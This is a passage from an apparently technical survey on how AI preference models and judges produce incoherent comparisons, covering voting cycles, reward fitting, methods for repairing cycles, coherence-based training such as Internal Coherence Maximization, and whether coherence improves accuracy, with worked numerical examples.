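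Restricting the form of the reward can cause worse failures. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a result by Ge and colleagues for rewards that are a weighted sum of fixed features. The best-fitting reward of this kind can rank one answer above another that everyone prefers.

### What the average person loses

Majority rule ignores how much people care, so developers may prefer to maximise average satisfaction. The fitted reward doesn't do this reliably either. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, three equally large groups rate summaries of different lengths:

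| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second group | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third group | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average, but they beat each of the others in 50.3% of comparisons, so the fitted reward ranks them first. Despite the tiny margin, a language model trained hard enough on the reward will favour medium summaries. In another of the paper's examples, the winner changes when a third answer's share of the pool rises from 2% to 4%. Making everyone's choices noisier can also change the winner, even though it doesn't change how much anyone likes an answer.

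More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a third of people prefer the first of two answers by 4 points and the rest prefer the second by 1.05 points. A random person then picks each answer half the time, just as if everyone were indifferent, although the first answer's average reward is 0.63 points higher. Shirali and colleagues prove that developers can't learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons. Knowing which comparisons came from the same person helps, and even two labels per person allow an approximate correction.

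Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how large the loss can be. They assume that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and that a parameter β sets how reliably choices follow utilities. At β = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time. Even then, if each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best possible average utility. Nash learning from human feedback comes close to this limit when β is large. It uses a preference model directly to find a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats more than half the time. For the majority cycle over A, B and C, it would produce each answer a third of the time.

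Standard training on a fitted reward has a much worse guarantee. When the language model has to stay close to its original behaviour, as is usual, the possible loss grows exponentially with β. But this result comes from unusual cases in which, according to *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026), the comparisons mostly involve answers that the original language model would rarely write. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, shows that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. If the compared answers come from the original language model and developers cap extreme rewards, the guarantee is within a constant factor of the best possible. Collecting comparisons on the model's own answers therefore removes the exponential loss, but not the limit that applies to every method.

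### Keeping several reward models

Developers can also avoid losing information by keeping the rewards separate. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes an ensemble in which the share of models that prefer one answer to another matches the share of people who do. The three reward models at the start of this section form such an ensemble for the three raters whose majority preferences make a cycle, because two thirds of the models and two thirds of the raters prefer the same answer in each pair. A single reward function has to give one answer in each pair a share of 100%, so its average squared error on these shares is at least 0.22, compared with zero for the ensemble.

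Finding a perfect ensemble is computationally hard even for a single prompt. But an approximate one can be small, because the number of models needed depends on the acceptable error, not on how many people there are. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues train the models one at a time, each on the error left by the earlier ones. In their experiments, the ensembles matched people's preferences more closely than the best possible single reward. The members don't necessarily correspond to real groups of people, since many different ensembles produce the same preference shares.

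They suggest training a separate language model on each reward. A system could then show users several answers, let them choose a model that suits them, or pick a model at random for each request. If we pick one of the three reward models at random and use it for all comparisons between A, B and C, the verdicts always fit a ranking, but if we pick again for each comparison, they form a cycle a third of the time.

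## Can incoherent answers be repaired after they are given?

Developers can repair a model's incoherent answers by replacing them with the nearest coherent set. The distance to that set also measures how incoherent the original answers were. The nearest set depends on how developers measure distance and how much they trust each answer, so these choices can determine how conflicts between answers are resolved.

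Suppose a preference model compares four answers, a, b, c and d, in all six pairs. Five of its log-odds exactly match the differences between scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The sixth should favour a over d by 3 but favours d over a by 3, perhaps because someone swapped the labels.

### Fitting one score to each answer

One repair fits scores to the log-odds by least squares, then replaces the log-odds with the differences between those scores. This is the first step of the Hodge decomposition. *Least Squares Ranking on Graphs* (Hirani, Kalyanaraman and Watts, 2010) traces the method to a 1976 scheme for ranking football teams.

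In the example, if every pair counts equally, a gets (1 + 2 − 3)/4 = 0 and b gets (−1 + 1 + 2)/4 = 0.5, so b ranks first. The fit spreads the error across the comparisons and changes five of the six.

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* also describes a version that minimises the absolute differences instead of their squares. This version is less sensitive to outliers but takes more computation. Here it changes only the comparison of a with d and recovers the original scores. The table shows three repairs, with each row shifted to add up to zero.

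| Repair | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, equal weights | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Least squares, a–d comparison at one tenth of the weight | 1.23 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.23 |
| Absolute differences, equal weights | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

With least squares, a wins only if the a–d comparison gets less than half the weight of each of the others. Developers can set these weights based on what they know about the judges. The numbers alone don't show that the a–d comparison is the mistake. If an expert had checked that pair and a careless rater had judged the rest, the absolute version would discard the best evidence.

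### Removing the fewest comparisons

If a judge returns only verdicts, developers can instead look for the smallest set of verdicts whose removal leaves no cycle (a minimum feedback arc set). According to *Faster FAST(Feedback Arc Set in Tournaments)* (2009), finding this set is equivalent to finding the order of the answers that contradicts the fewest verdicts. In the example, every cycle includes "d beats a". Deleting that verdict leaves the order a-b-c-d, so a wins. Reversing it gives the same order but adds a verdict the judge never gave.

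Eight answers have 40,320 possible orders, which a computer can check quickly, but twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Some exact methods are faster than checking every order, but probably none is fast in every case. *Upper bounds on minimum size of feedback arc set of directed multigraphs* (2024) cites a 2007 proof by Charbit, Thomassé and Yeo that the problem is NP-hard even when every pair has a verdict.

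Approximating the minimum is easier. *Approximation Schemes for the Betweenness Problem in Tournaments and Related Ranking Problems* (2009) gives a polynomial-time method that comes within any chosen percentage of it. But for a margin of 10%, the bound on its running time includes a factor of 2 to the power of roughly a million, so the guarantee is mainly of theoretical interest. A simpler method ranks answers by their number of wins, as least squares does with a full set of verdicts. *Tournament Ranking* (2026) cites a paper showing that this gives a good ranking.

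Many programs use a greedy procedure that Eades, Lin and Smyth published in 1993. It moves any answer with no losses to the front of the order and any answer with no wins to the back. If neither kind exists, it puts the answer with the most wins minus losses next in line at the front. Then it repeats this with the remaining answers.

In the example, a and b both start with two wins and one loss. If the procedure picks a first, it finds the order a-b-c-d and deletes one verdict. If it picks b first, it has to delete two verdicts, and b ranks first. The result depends on how the program breaks ties.

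*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) measures how inconsistent a language model's comparisons are by estimating the size of the minimum feedback arc set, which is the smallest set of comparisons whose deletion would remove every cycle. The size changed with small variations in the prompt, so a repair may delete different comparisons after a trivial rewording.

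### Repairing an AI judge during training

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied cycle removal to language-model training in *Voting with the Graph*, which first appeared in October 2025 as *Taming the Judge*. Their method replaces human raters with an AI judge and works as follows:

1. The language model writes several answers to a prompt, and the judge compares every pair. It may declare a tie.
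2. A program draws an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison, and no arrow for a tie.
3. The greedy procedure puts the answers in order, and the program deletes every arrow that points backwards.
4. Each answer's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses.
5. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward, divides by the spread, and makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

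In the four-answer example, wins minus losses for a, b, c and d are 1, 1, −1 and −1 before the repair. If the program deletes "d beats a", they become 2, 1, −1 and −2, so the language model now learns to prefer a to b.

Liu and colleagues measured how often conflicts occur by giving several judges four answers to each question. The share of questions that produced a cycle ranged from 5.0% for GPT-5.2 to 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Choosing at random within each pair would produce a cycle on 62.5% of questions.

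Fewer cycles didn't mean greater accuracy. Among four sets of instructions for the same judge, the set that produced the fewest cycles (2.3%) also had the lowest accuracy (76.8%), and the set that produced the most (6.7%) had the highest (85.7%). Liu and colleagues explain that cautious instructions lead to more ties, which leaves fewer verdicts that could form a cycle.

They then trained Qwen3-14B on 1,000 prompts, with a larger Qwen model as the judge. The table compares the repaired rewards with plain win rates. Arena-Hard scores are percentages, and the other two tests use a ten-point scale.

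| Test | Before training | Win rates | Repaired rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, overall | 49.1 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| Arena-Hard, code | 47.0 | 49.0 | 53.2 |
| Arena-Hard, mathematics | 45.0 | 47.0 | 47.2 |
| Arena-Hard, writing | 55.3 | 58.8 | 58.3 |
| MT-Bench, first question | 7.31 | 7.58 | 8.06 |
| MT-Bench, follow-up question | 6.74 | 7.10 | 7.54 |
| WritingBench | 7.95 | 8.44 | 8.56 |

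Each figure is the average of five training runs. The overall Arena-Hard scores varied by about one point between runs, so a gain of 1.3 points is weak evidence. The gains on code, WritingBench and the first MT-Bench question are more convincing. With the smaller Qwen3-8B and a different training algorithm, the overall Arena-Hard gain was only 0.6 points, and the WritingBench score didn't improve. Other language models graded all three tests, and people might not agree that the answers improved.

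When there are no ties or cycles, the repaired rewards rank the answers exactly as win rates do. Any benefit over using win rates must therefore come from the minority of prompts with a cycle, or from a difference in how the two methods treat ties.

Other repairs did about as well. On Arena-Hard, least squares scored 52.5, deleting verdicts at random scored 51.6, and reversing suspect verdicts scored 51.0. Liu and colleagues conclude that deleting a suspect verdict is safer than reversing it. That is plausible, but the differences between these scores are close to the variation between runs.

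The theoretical argument is that wrong verdicts appear in more cycles than right ones. Suppose the judge wrongly prefers the sixth-best answer to the best. Each of the four answers ranked between them completes a cycle if the judge correctly places it below the best and above the sixth-best. If each verdict is right with probability 0.8, there are 4 × 0.64 = 2.56 such cycles on average. In simulations with 8 to 12 answers, 85% of the verdicts that the greedy procedure deleted were wrong, compared with 20% of all verdicts.

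The simulations assume that a true ranking exists and that errors are independent. Even then, some errors don't make the verdicts incoherent. If the judge's only mistake is to prefer the second-best answer to the best, its verdicts still fit a ranking, so repairing incoherence doesn't correct the mistake.

### Three ways to cut a cycle

If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, deleting any one verdict removes the cycle, but each deletion produces a different winner:

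| Deleted verdict | Order that remains |
|---|---|
| a beats b | b, c, a |
| b beats c | c, a, b |
| c beats a | a, b, c |

These orders are exactly the individual rankings of the three raters whose majority preferences form this cycle. A repair that seems to remove noise would therefore keep one rater's ranking and discard the other two. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may delete valid preferences when a cycle is genuine.

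After the later steps of their method, the arbitrary choice no longer shows in the rewards. When the program deletes "c beats a", the rewards for a, b and c are 1, 0 and −1. If the judge had consistently ranked them a-b-c, the rewards would have been 2, 0 and −2. Dividing by the spread makes the two sets identical, so training favours a equally strongly in both cases. Least squares gives all three answers in the cycle the same score, so training favours none of them.

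The online essay *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* represents preferences as arrows between options and looks for the complete rankings that require adding or removing the fewest arrows. Reversing an arrow counts as two changes. The essay proves that the same rankings can be found by taking each minimum feedback arc set (a smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycles), deleting it from the original arrows, and listing every order that fits those that remain.

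The essay calls the number of rankings tied for closest "confusion". It is 3 for the simple cycle. Over all possible sets of arrows, including incomplete ones, it averages 2.6 for three options, 4.9 for four and 9.4 for five. Only about 10% of the sets with five options have a single closest ranking. The essay conjectures that the average grows without limit as options are added.

A repair can also overturn a preference that the judge stated directly. Suppose a beats b, b beats both c and d, and both c and d beat a, and the judge gives no verdict between c and d. Deleting "a beats b" removes both cycles, so the closest rankings are b-c-d-a and b-d-c-a, which both put b above a even though the judge preferred a to b.

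The essay proves that if every option in one group beats every option outside it, all the closest rankings keep that group on top. A cycle among the three best options therefore can't lift a bad option above them. But the number of equally close rankings multiplies with each separate cycle. If ten three-way cycles are stacked so that every option in one cycle beats every option in the cycles below, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, equally close rankings.

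Developers can avoid some of these ties if they weight each preference by the model's confidence in it. If the model prefers a to b and b to c with probability 0.70 each, but c to a with only 0.60, deleting the weakest preference makes a the winner. This works only if the model tends to be less confident in the preferences that are wrong.

### Choosing compatible statements

To repair a model's answers to factual questions, a system has to identify which answers conflict. In *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022) introduced ConCoRD, a system that uses a second model to find these conflicts. In one of their examples, a question-answering model says that a sparrow is a bird and that a bird has feet, but denies that a sparrow has feet.

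ConCoRD first collects several possible answers to each question, with the model's probability for each. The second model then predicts whether pairs of answers contradict or imply each other. Finally, a program searches for the best combination with one answer per question. This is a weighted satisfiability problem, in which a combination may break conditions but is penalized for each one it breaks.

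Suppose a model gives Tbilisi a probability of 0.55 and Kabul 0.45 as the capital of Afghanistan. For the capital of Georgia, it gives Tbilisi 0.9 and Atlanta 0.1. ConCoRD multiplies the odds of the chosen answers, so Tbilisi for both questions scores 1.22 × 9 = 11, while Kabul and Tbilisi score 0.82 × 9 = 7.4. If the second model assigns a 90% probability to Tbilisi not being the capital of both, the first combination's score is multiplied by 0.1 and falls to 1.1, so Kabul and Tbilisi now have the higher score.

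A setting β between 0 and 1 controls how much weight ConCoRD gives the original model relative to the second one. ConCoRD raises the odds to the power β and the penalties to the power 1 − β. At β = 0.5 the repair works as above, but at β = 0.9 Tbilisi is again the answer to both questions, with a score of 6.9 against 6.0. Mitchell and colleagues chose β by testing values on separate questions with known answers, so the repair needed some outside evidence.

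On yes/no questions about facts such as what animals can do, ConCoRD raised one model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 0.831 to 0.914. It also raised the accuracy of LXMERT, which answers questions about images, from 65.6% to 70.6%. These models are old and small by current standards, so the size of the gains may not carry over to newer models.

Mitchell and colleagues also replaced the second model's judgements with logical rules that people had collected. The first model's answers became slightly more coherent (0.934 versus 0.920) but less accurate (0.862 versus 0.914).

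### Batches repaired separately

ConCoRD compares only answers in the same batch, and the other repair methods also need all the related comparisons at once. If developers repair two batches separately, the repaired answers can contradict each other even where the original answers agreed.

Suppose one batch contains the cycle "a beats b, b beats c, c beats a" and another contains "a beats b, b beats d, d beats a". If the first repair deletes "a beats b", leaving the order b-c-a, and the second deletes "b beats d", leaving d-a-b, the repaired batches rank a and b in opposite orders, even though a beat b in both originals. Repairing the batches together would have removed both cycles by deleting only "a beats b".

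Answers can also conflict across batches that are each consistent on their own. If a beats b in one batch, b beats c in another and c beats a in a third, no single batch contains a cycle, so a program that checks the batches one at a time changes nothing.

This matters little in training like Liu and colleagues', because each prompt has its own answers and only the rewards within a prompt need to fit together. It matters more when developers compare many background models z over a long search, because the same candidates may appear again in different batches.

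Developers could store all the answers and repair them together. Mitchell and colleagues describe an earlier system, BeliefBank, that keeps a model's answers in a permanent memory and checks them against rules written in advance. But a new answer can change how the old ones are best repaired, and developers may already have trained a model on the old answers.

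## Can models be trained to give answers that fit together?

Developers have to repair each new batch of answers, but training can change the model so that its answers are more likely to fit together in the first place. Developers can choose a form of model that promotes coherence, penalize incoherence during training, or search for training labels that agree with one another.

### Building coherence in

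If a network gives each answer one score and derives every comparison from those scores, all loop sums are zero throughout training. The same holds for conditionals derived from the scores of whole objects.

Developers can also build in a weaker guarantee, that the order in which two answers are presented doesn't affect the preference between them. Suppose a preference model gives a over b log-odds of 1.4 when a comes first, and gives b over a log-odds of −0.6 when b comes first. Half the difference, (1.4 + 0.6)/2, is 1 for a over b, and the same rule gives −1 for b over a. The model can still produce cycles, and each comparison takes two runs.

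Neither design guarantees equal scores for equivalent wordings. To guarantee them, developers would have to convert every text to a standard form before scoring it. A program can do this for dates or sums, but ordinary text would need another model to identify texts with the same meaning. That model could be incoherent too, for example if it matches the first text with the second and the second with the third, but not the first with the third.

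Turning scores into probabilities also takes a lot of computation. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are about 3.5 × 10⁸⁹ possible texts of twenty words, and the normalising constant is a sum over all of them. A language model that writes one word at a time avoids this sum by normalising only the choice of each next word. Twenty sums of 30,000 terms are then enough, and the products of the next-word probabilities always form a joint distribution over texts. But this distribution gives the probability that someone would write a text, which is different from the probability that the text is true.

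A network could estimate log p(z) similarly, by judging each statement on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true. This gives a single total for a fixed order of statements. If the network also judges them in other orders, its design doesn't guarantee that the totals will agree.

### Penalising contradictions

A preference model that reads both answers can learn to avoid cycles if its training loss includes a penalty for them. If s(a,b) is the log-odds of a over b, one such loss is:

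Loss = sum over labelled pairs of −ln P(human's choice) + λ × sum over sampled triples of (s(a,b) + s(b,c) + s(c,a))²

The number λ sets how much coherence counts relative to the human labels. Suppose the model prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, each with log-odds of 1, so the loop sum is 3. A person has picked a over b, and nobody has compared the other pairs. With λ = 0.1, the penalty's slope for each log-odds is 0.1 × 2 × 3 = 0.6. The label's slope for a over b is −0.27, because the model gave the person's choice a probability of 0.73. Training moves each log-odds against its total slope, here by half its size:

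| Comparison | Log-odds before | Slope from penalty | Slope from label | Log-odds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 1 | 0.60 | −0.27 | 0.83 |
| b over c | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.70 |
| c over a | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Loop sum | 3 | | | 2.23 |

If training continues, the log-odds for a over b stay positive and the other two become negative, so the model ends up with the order a-c-b. The single human label determines the whole ranking. In a real network, the step changes shared weights, not the log-odds directly, so the amounts differ and the answers to other questions change too.

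The penalty can also make correct predictions worse. For the three raters whose majority preferences form a cycle, the correct probability for each link is 0.67, but training with λ = 0.1 settles at 0.55. To allow for divided groups, developers could instead penalise only the amount by which the three probabilities, added in either direction around the cycle, exceed 2. This penalty is zero for the three raters.

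Wu and colleagues used a penalty of this kind when they trained a reward model on human ratings of open-ended conversations, penalising it for scoring paraphrases differently. Of the models they compared, this one lost the least accuracy when they altered the inputs. It also held up better against changes that are nothing like paraphrases, and a stronger penalty helped more. This is encouraging, because developers can't write a penalty for every possible change. ConvexDA, a remedy from 2023, also trained on reworded examples but didn't penalise the model for scoring them differently.

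### Training separate models against one another

Developers can apply the penalty even when the three comparisons come from different models. Suppose one developer's model compares a with b, another's compares b with c, and a third's compares c with a. The developers only have to share their models' log-odds, not weights or training data. Each can then calculate the loop sum and adjust their own model while treating the other two log-odds as fixed.

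The models can easily overcorrect. If the loop sum is 3 and each of the three developers lowers their own log-odds by 3 to remove it, the new loop sum is −6. Taking small steps or updating one model at a time avoids this. Developers can also make smaller changes to a model they trust more, as with the weights in a repair.

Training models to match each other's outputs is an older idea. *Information Theoretic Co-Training* (McAllester, 2018) describes one model that predicts a hypothesis z from past data and another that confirms z from later data. If the two models only had to match, they could always output the same z. McAllester therefore uses mutual information, which measures how much the past data reveal about z. Mutual information is zero if z never changes. It is 0.53 bits if z is a yes-or-no hypothesis, both values are equally common, and the predictor is right 90% of the time.

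### Searching for labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use coherence to replace human labels. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), starts with a pretrained language model and a set of unlabelled claims, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". It looks for true/false labels that maximise:

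α × (sum of log P(label given all the other labels)) − (number of contradictions)

The first part, mutual predictability, measures how well the model can predict each label from the others. A program shows the model the other labelled claims as examples and reads off the probability of the remaining label. The second part counts the pairs of labels that break a simple rule, such as that A can't be better than B while B is better than A. Wen and colleagues usually set α to 50 and lowered it to 20 or 30 if the search moved too slowly.

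The search works as follows:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks a claim, preferably one related to a claim that already has a label, and gives it the label the model finds most likely.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent labels for the two claims and keeps the best combination.
4. It keeps the change if the objective rises, and sometimes even if it falls.

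Accepting some bad changes helps the search escape poor early labels. At first, the search has a 61% chance of accepting a change that lowers the objective by 5, but by the hundredth step the chance is about 6%. The model then trains on the finished labels.

Mutual predictability is Besag's log pseudo-likelihood applied to labels instead of plants. ICM uses it to search for labels under a fixed model, whereas Besag used it to fit a model's parameters to known data. The weakness with near-duplicates therefore remains. For the two husky sentences, "both true" is nine times as probable as "both false", but their pseudo-likelihoods are 0.998 and 0.980. Each label predicts the other almost perfectly in both cases, so the measure gives little basis for choosing the correct pair.

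The accuracy figures are nevertheless high:

| Task | Trained on human or reference labels | Trained on GPT-4o's labels | Trained on ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school mathematics | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Picking the more helpful and harmless answer | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |

The human labels for the last task came from one person per pair, whereas the test used the majority vote of four people. ICM also had some outside help on the misconceptions task, because its consistency rule grouped answers that had the same correct label, according to Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026). One obviously false answer could therefore determine the labels of several harder ones.

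Wen and colleagues also trained reward models this way. Preference examples are often too long for many to fit in one prompt, so they split the data into parts, trained a model on all but one part, and used it to relabel the remaining part. With 5,000 unlabelled pairs, the average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, was 0.69 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.79 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Both did better than the same models trained on 512 human labels. Training on 5,000 human labels gave better results than ICM for Sonnet but slightly worse results for Haiku.

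They then used the Sonnet reward model to train a chatbot. On average, this chatbot matched one trained with a reward model based on human labels. It scored higher on conversation and safety but lower on mathematics and code. Another reward model graded both chatbots, so they may differ in ways it couldn't detect. These tests measured accuracy and answer quality, not whether the new reward models contradicted themselves less often.

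Shrivastava and colleagues found that much simpler methods come close. One labels some claims, uses those labels as examples for labelling more, and removes contradictions after each round. In prompting tests, it closed 83% to 100% of the gap between a model with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. It doesn't calculate mutual predictability, although using old labels to choose new ones may increase it indirectly. With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, correct labels raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, while the simple methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM at that size. Doing so would have taken a lot of computing time, since labelling just 256 examples took hours on four high-end chips.

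### A theory of coherence optimisation

A possible explanation for these results comes from Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They define coherence as the logarithm of the joint probability that a model gives to a complete set of answers, one per question:

log₂ P(answer 1) + log₂ P(answer 2 given answer 1) + log₂ P(answer 3 given answers 1 and 2) + …

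Coherence in this sense is a matter of degree, so a set of answers can be free of contradictions and still have low coherence. In one of their examples, a model predicts which sauces a person eats with burgers and with fries. Mayonnaise with both has a probability of 0.3, while the pair of mustard with burgers and ketchup with fries has a probability of 0.175. Mayonnaise with both is the most coherent pair of answers, even though mustard is the more likely answer for burgers alone (0.35 against 0.3).

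Their first main theorem concerns overfitting. Suppose we know the correct answers to N randomly chosen questions. With probability 1 − δ, the difference between a set's accuracy on those questions and its accuracy on all questions is at most:

√((−2 × coherence + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

For a set of answers with a coherence of −100 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 32 percentage points with 1,000 known answers and 10 points with 10,000. A more coherent set has a tighter limit because fewer sets are that probable, so one of them is less likely to match the known answers by luck.

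According to the second theorem, the probabilities should come from the model closest, in KL divergence, to the distribution that generated the correct answers, because this choice maximises a lower bound on accuracy in the worst cases. Qiu and colleagues take a pretrained language model to be the best available approximation of that distribution. They caution that a method with the best lower bound may still be less accurate than others in typical cases, and they haven't compared this method with others experimentally.

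Both theorems use known answers, but ICM and similar methods have none for the task. Qiu and colleagues argue that pretraining supplies the missing information. They conjecture that maximising coherence alone is equivalent to using known answers if the number of unlabelled questions is right. Their argument for this is heuristic, so the case most important for unsupervised training remains unproven.

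The theory also assumes that the order of the questions doesn't affect the total. For two answers, this means:

P(answer 1) × P(answer 2 given answer 1) = P(answer 2) × P(answer 1 given answer 2)

This is the compatibility condition for conditionals, so the theory assumes that the model's conditional judgements already fit one joint distribution. Language models satisfy this only approximately, because the order of examples in a prompt affects their answers. Qiu and colleagues leave the size of the error as an open question.

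Finding the most coherent set directly would take too long, so they use Gibbs sampling, which redraws the answer to one randomly chosen question at a time. They prove that this favours coherent sets in the long run, and point out that each step still makes sense if the order condition fails. But when it fails, the long-run result may match neither model, as in the example of the helpfulness and accuracy models. Sampling can also get stuck. If nobody eats mayonnaise with only one of the two foods, changing one answer at a time never leads from mustard and ketchup to mayonnaise with both.

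Qiu and colleagues relate several existing methods to this objective. Debate is Gibbs sampling with two questions, one for each side's argument. ICM is a close variant in which each label depends on all the others, not just the earlier ones.

### Choosing which questions to train on

ICM takes its related questions from fixed templates. Its rule for preferences swaps the order of the two answers being compared. Each prompt in that data set has only two answers, so no preference cycle could arise. Templates take little effort to use and are usually correct, but a model may learn to answer the templated questions consistently without becoming more coherent on other questions.

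Random sampling covers more kinds of conflict but easily misses rare ones. Comparing 1,000 background models gives about 166 million triples, so training can cover only a small share of them. Long conflicts, such as the loop of 101 statements, are even harder to find.

The alternative is to have a second model, an adversary, look for contradictions. For preferences, the adversary's reward could be the squared loop sum of the answers it picks, while the preference model trains to reduce the same quantity. This resembles cross-examination in debate, except that the contradictions are used for training instead of being shown to a judge. UK AISI suggests that adversarial games and active learning, in which a model chooses its own training examples, may help find related questions.

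An adversary may also propose constraints that don't hold. "This drug is safe" and "This drug is safe for healthy adults" look similar, but they shouldn't get the same probability. If the adversary presents them as equivalent, training on that constraint makes the model worse. People or a trusted program therefore need to check the proposed constraints, which is easy for a swapped pair but hard for a chain of a hundred claims.

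### How the training can fail

A preference model that always answers 0.5 passes the swapped-order test and has loop sums of zero. Human labels discourage this, but coherence training is most useful where labels are scarce. When Wen and colleagues removed the contradiction rule, ICM almost always gave every claim in the helpfulness task the same label. The rule's wording also matters, because "two different answers can't both be true" still allows a model to call every answer false.

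A model that gave every recording a 3 would never contradict itself, but its scores would often be wrong. A separate measure of accuracy helps to detect such failures. Jeung and colleagues, for example, report the average error of models that score recordings of robots.

Training can also spread mistakes between models. Suppose the correct log-odds for a over b, b over c and c over a are 1, 1 and −2. Two models give the correct values for the first two pairs, but the third model gives log-odds of 1 for c over a. The loop sum is then 3 instead of 0. Spreading the correction evenly lowers all three log-odds to 0, so the two models that were correct no longer have a preference.

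The evidence on how mistakes spread is mixed and comes from single models. When all of ICM's starting labels were wrong, accuracy on the misconceptions task fell only moderately, because later steps corrected many of them. But when Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code on the helpfulness task, the labels reached about 75% accuracy and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. The cause is unclear. Shrivastava and colleagues had confirmed the settings with Wen and colleagues, and other researchers told them of similar problems.

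A method can also find labels that fit together but follow the wrong concept. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) asked models to label political statements as factually correct or not. Nearly every method without correct labels for the task produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. The study used a simpler relative of ICM, not ICM itself. Wen and colleagues found a related limit when they defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem pointed to that rule.

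Without correct answers, it is hard to know when to stop sampling. Qiu and colleagues ran forty rounds of Gibbs sampling on school mathematics questions with a small language model. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%, but the best round of each run averaged 45.9%, and finding that round requires the correct answers. In earlier runs, the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow set. The researchers reduced this problem by drawing half of the new answers without reference to the current ones.

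Training separate models to agree can also remove disagreement that might have exposed a doubtful answer. If five reward models make independent errors and each learns to give the average of their scores, that average is as accurate as before, but the models no longer disagree. If the training also makes their errors on new answers similar, averaging their scores removes less of the error. Developers can limit these losses by keeping copies of the original models and reserving some coherence checks for testing. Once a model has trained on a check, passing it is weaker evidence that the model is coherent elsewhere.

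## Does making judgements coherent make them more accurate?

Repair and training can make a model's answers fit together, but developers usually also want the answers to be right. The best reason to expect coherence to help is a theorem that began with de Finetti. By this theorem, for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is closer to the truth, whatever the truth turns out to be.

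### A small guaranteed gain

Take a model that gives claim A a probability of 0.6 and not-A a probability of 0.5. We score each probability by its squared distance from 1 if the claim is true and from 0 if it is false, then add up the two scores:

| Probabilities for A and not-A | Total error if A is true | Total error if A is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.410 | 0.610 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |

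Moving to the nearest coherent pair lowers the total in both cases. If we plot the two probabilities as a point on a plane, the truth lies at (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the coherent pairs form the line between these points. The point on that line nearest to (0.6, 0.5) is closer to both ends than (0.6, 0.5) is. With more claims, the line becomes a solid shape whose corners are the possible combinations of true and false, and the same argument works.

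De Finetti used squared error. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) extended the theorem to every continuous penalty that is "proper", meaning that people expect the lowest penalty when they report the probability they believe. Someone who believes 0.6 expects a squared error of 0.24 if they report 0.6 and 0.2425 if they report 0.65. Absolute error isn't proper, because the same person would expect 0.48 for reporting 0.6 and only 0.47 for reporting 0.65. The guarantee also fails for absolute error. In the example, the total absolute error is 0.9 or 1.1 both before and after the move. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) shows that the guarantee can hold even when the total penalty isn't a sum of separate penalties for each claim.

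The guaranteed gain is only 0.005, the squared distance between the two pairs. With squared error, the only coherent answers certain to have a lower error than the original pair are those that give A a probability between about 0.547 and 0.552. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer one coherent answer to another. Predd and colleagues prove that no coherent set of probabilities has a lower error than another in every case. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have a total error of 0.02 if A is true and 1.62 if it is false, and these errors are reversed for probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9.

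The guarantee also covers only the total error. If A is true and we only care about A, moving from 0.6 to 0.55 raises the error from 0.16 to 0.20. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) give an election example in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. A model assigns a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%, which is impossible. The nearest coherent answer is 0.45 for both. If the true probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, this repair moves the first forecast from exactly right to 0.05 too high, although the total squared error falls from 0.04 to 0.025.

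Whether a repair improves accuracy also depends on the penalty used to measure it. In the earlier example of 0.99 for A and 0.5 for not-A, averaging the log-odds gave A 0.909. This lowers the logarithmic penalty whether A is true or false, but if A is false it raises the total squared error from 1.23 to 1.65.

### Are coherent forecasters better forecasters?

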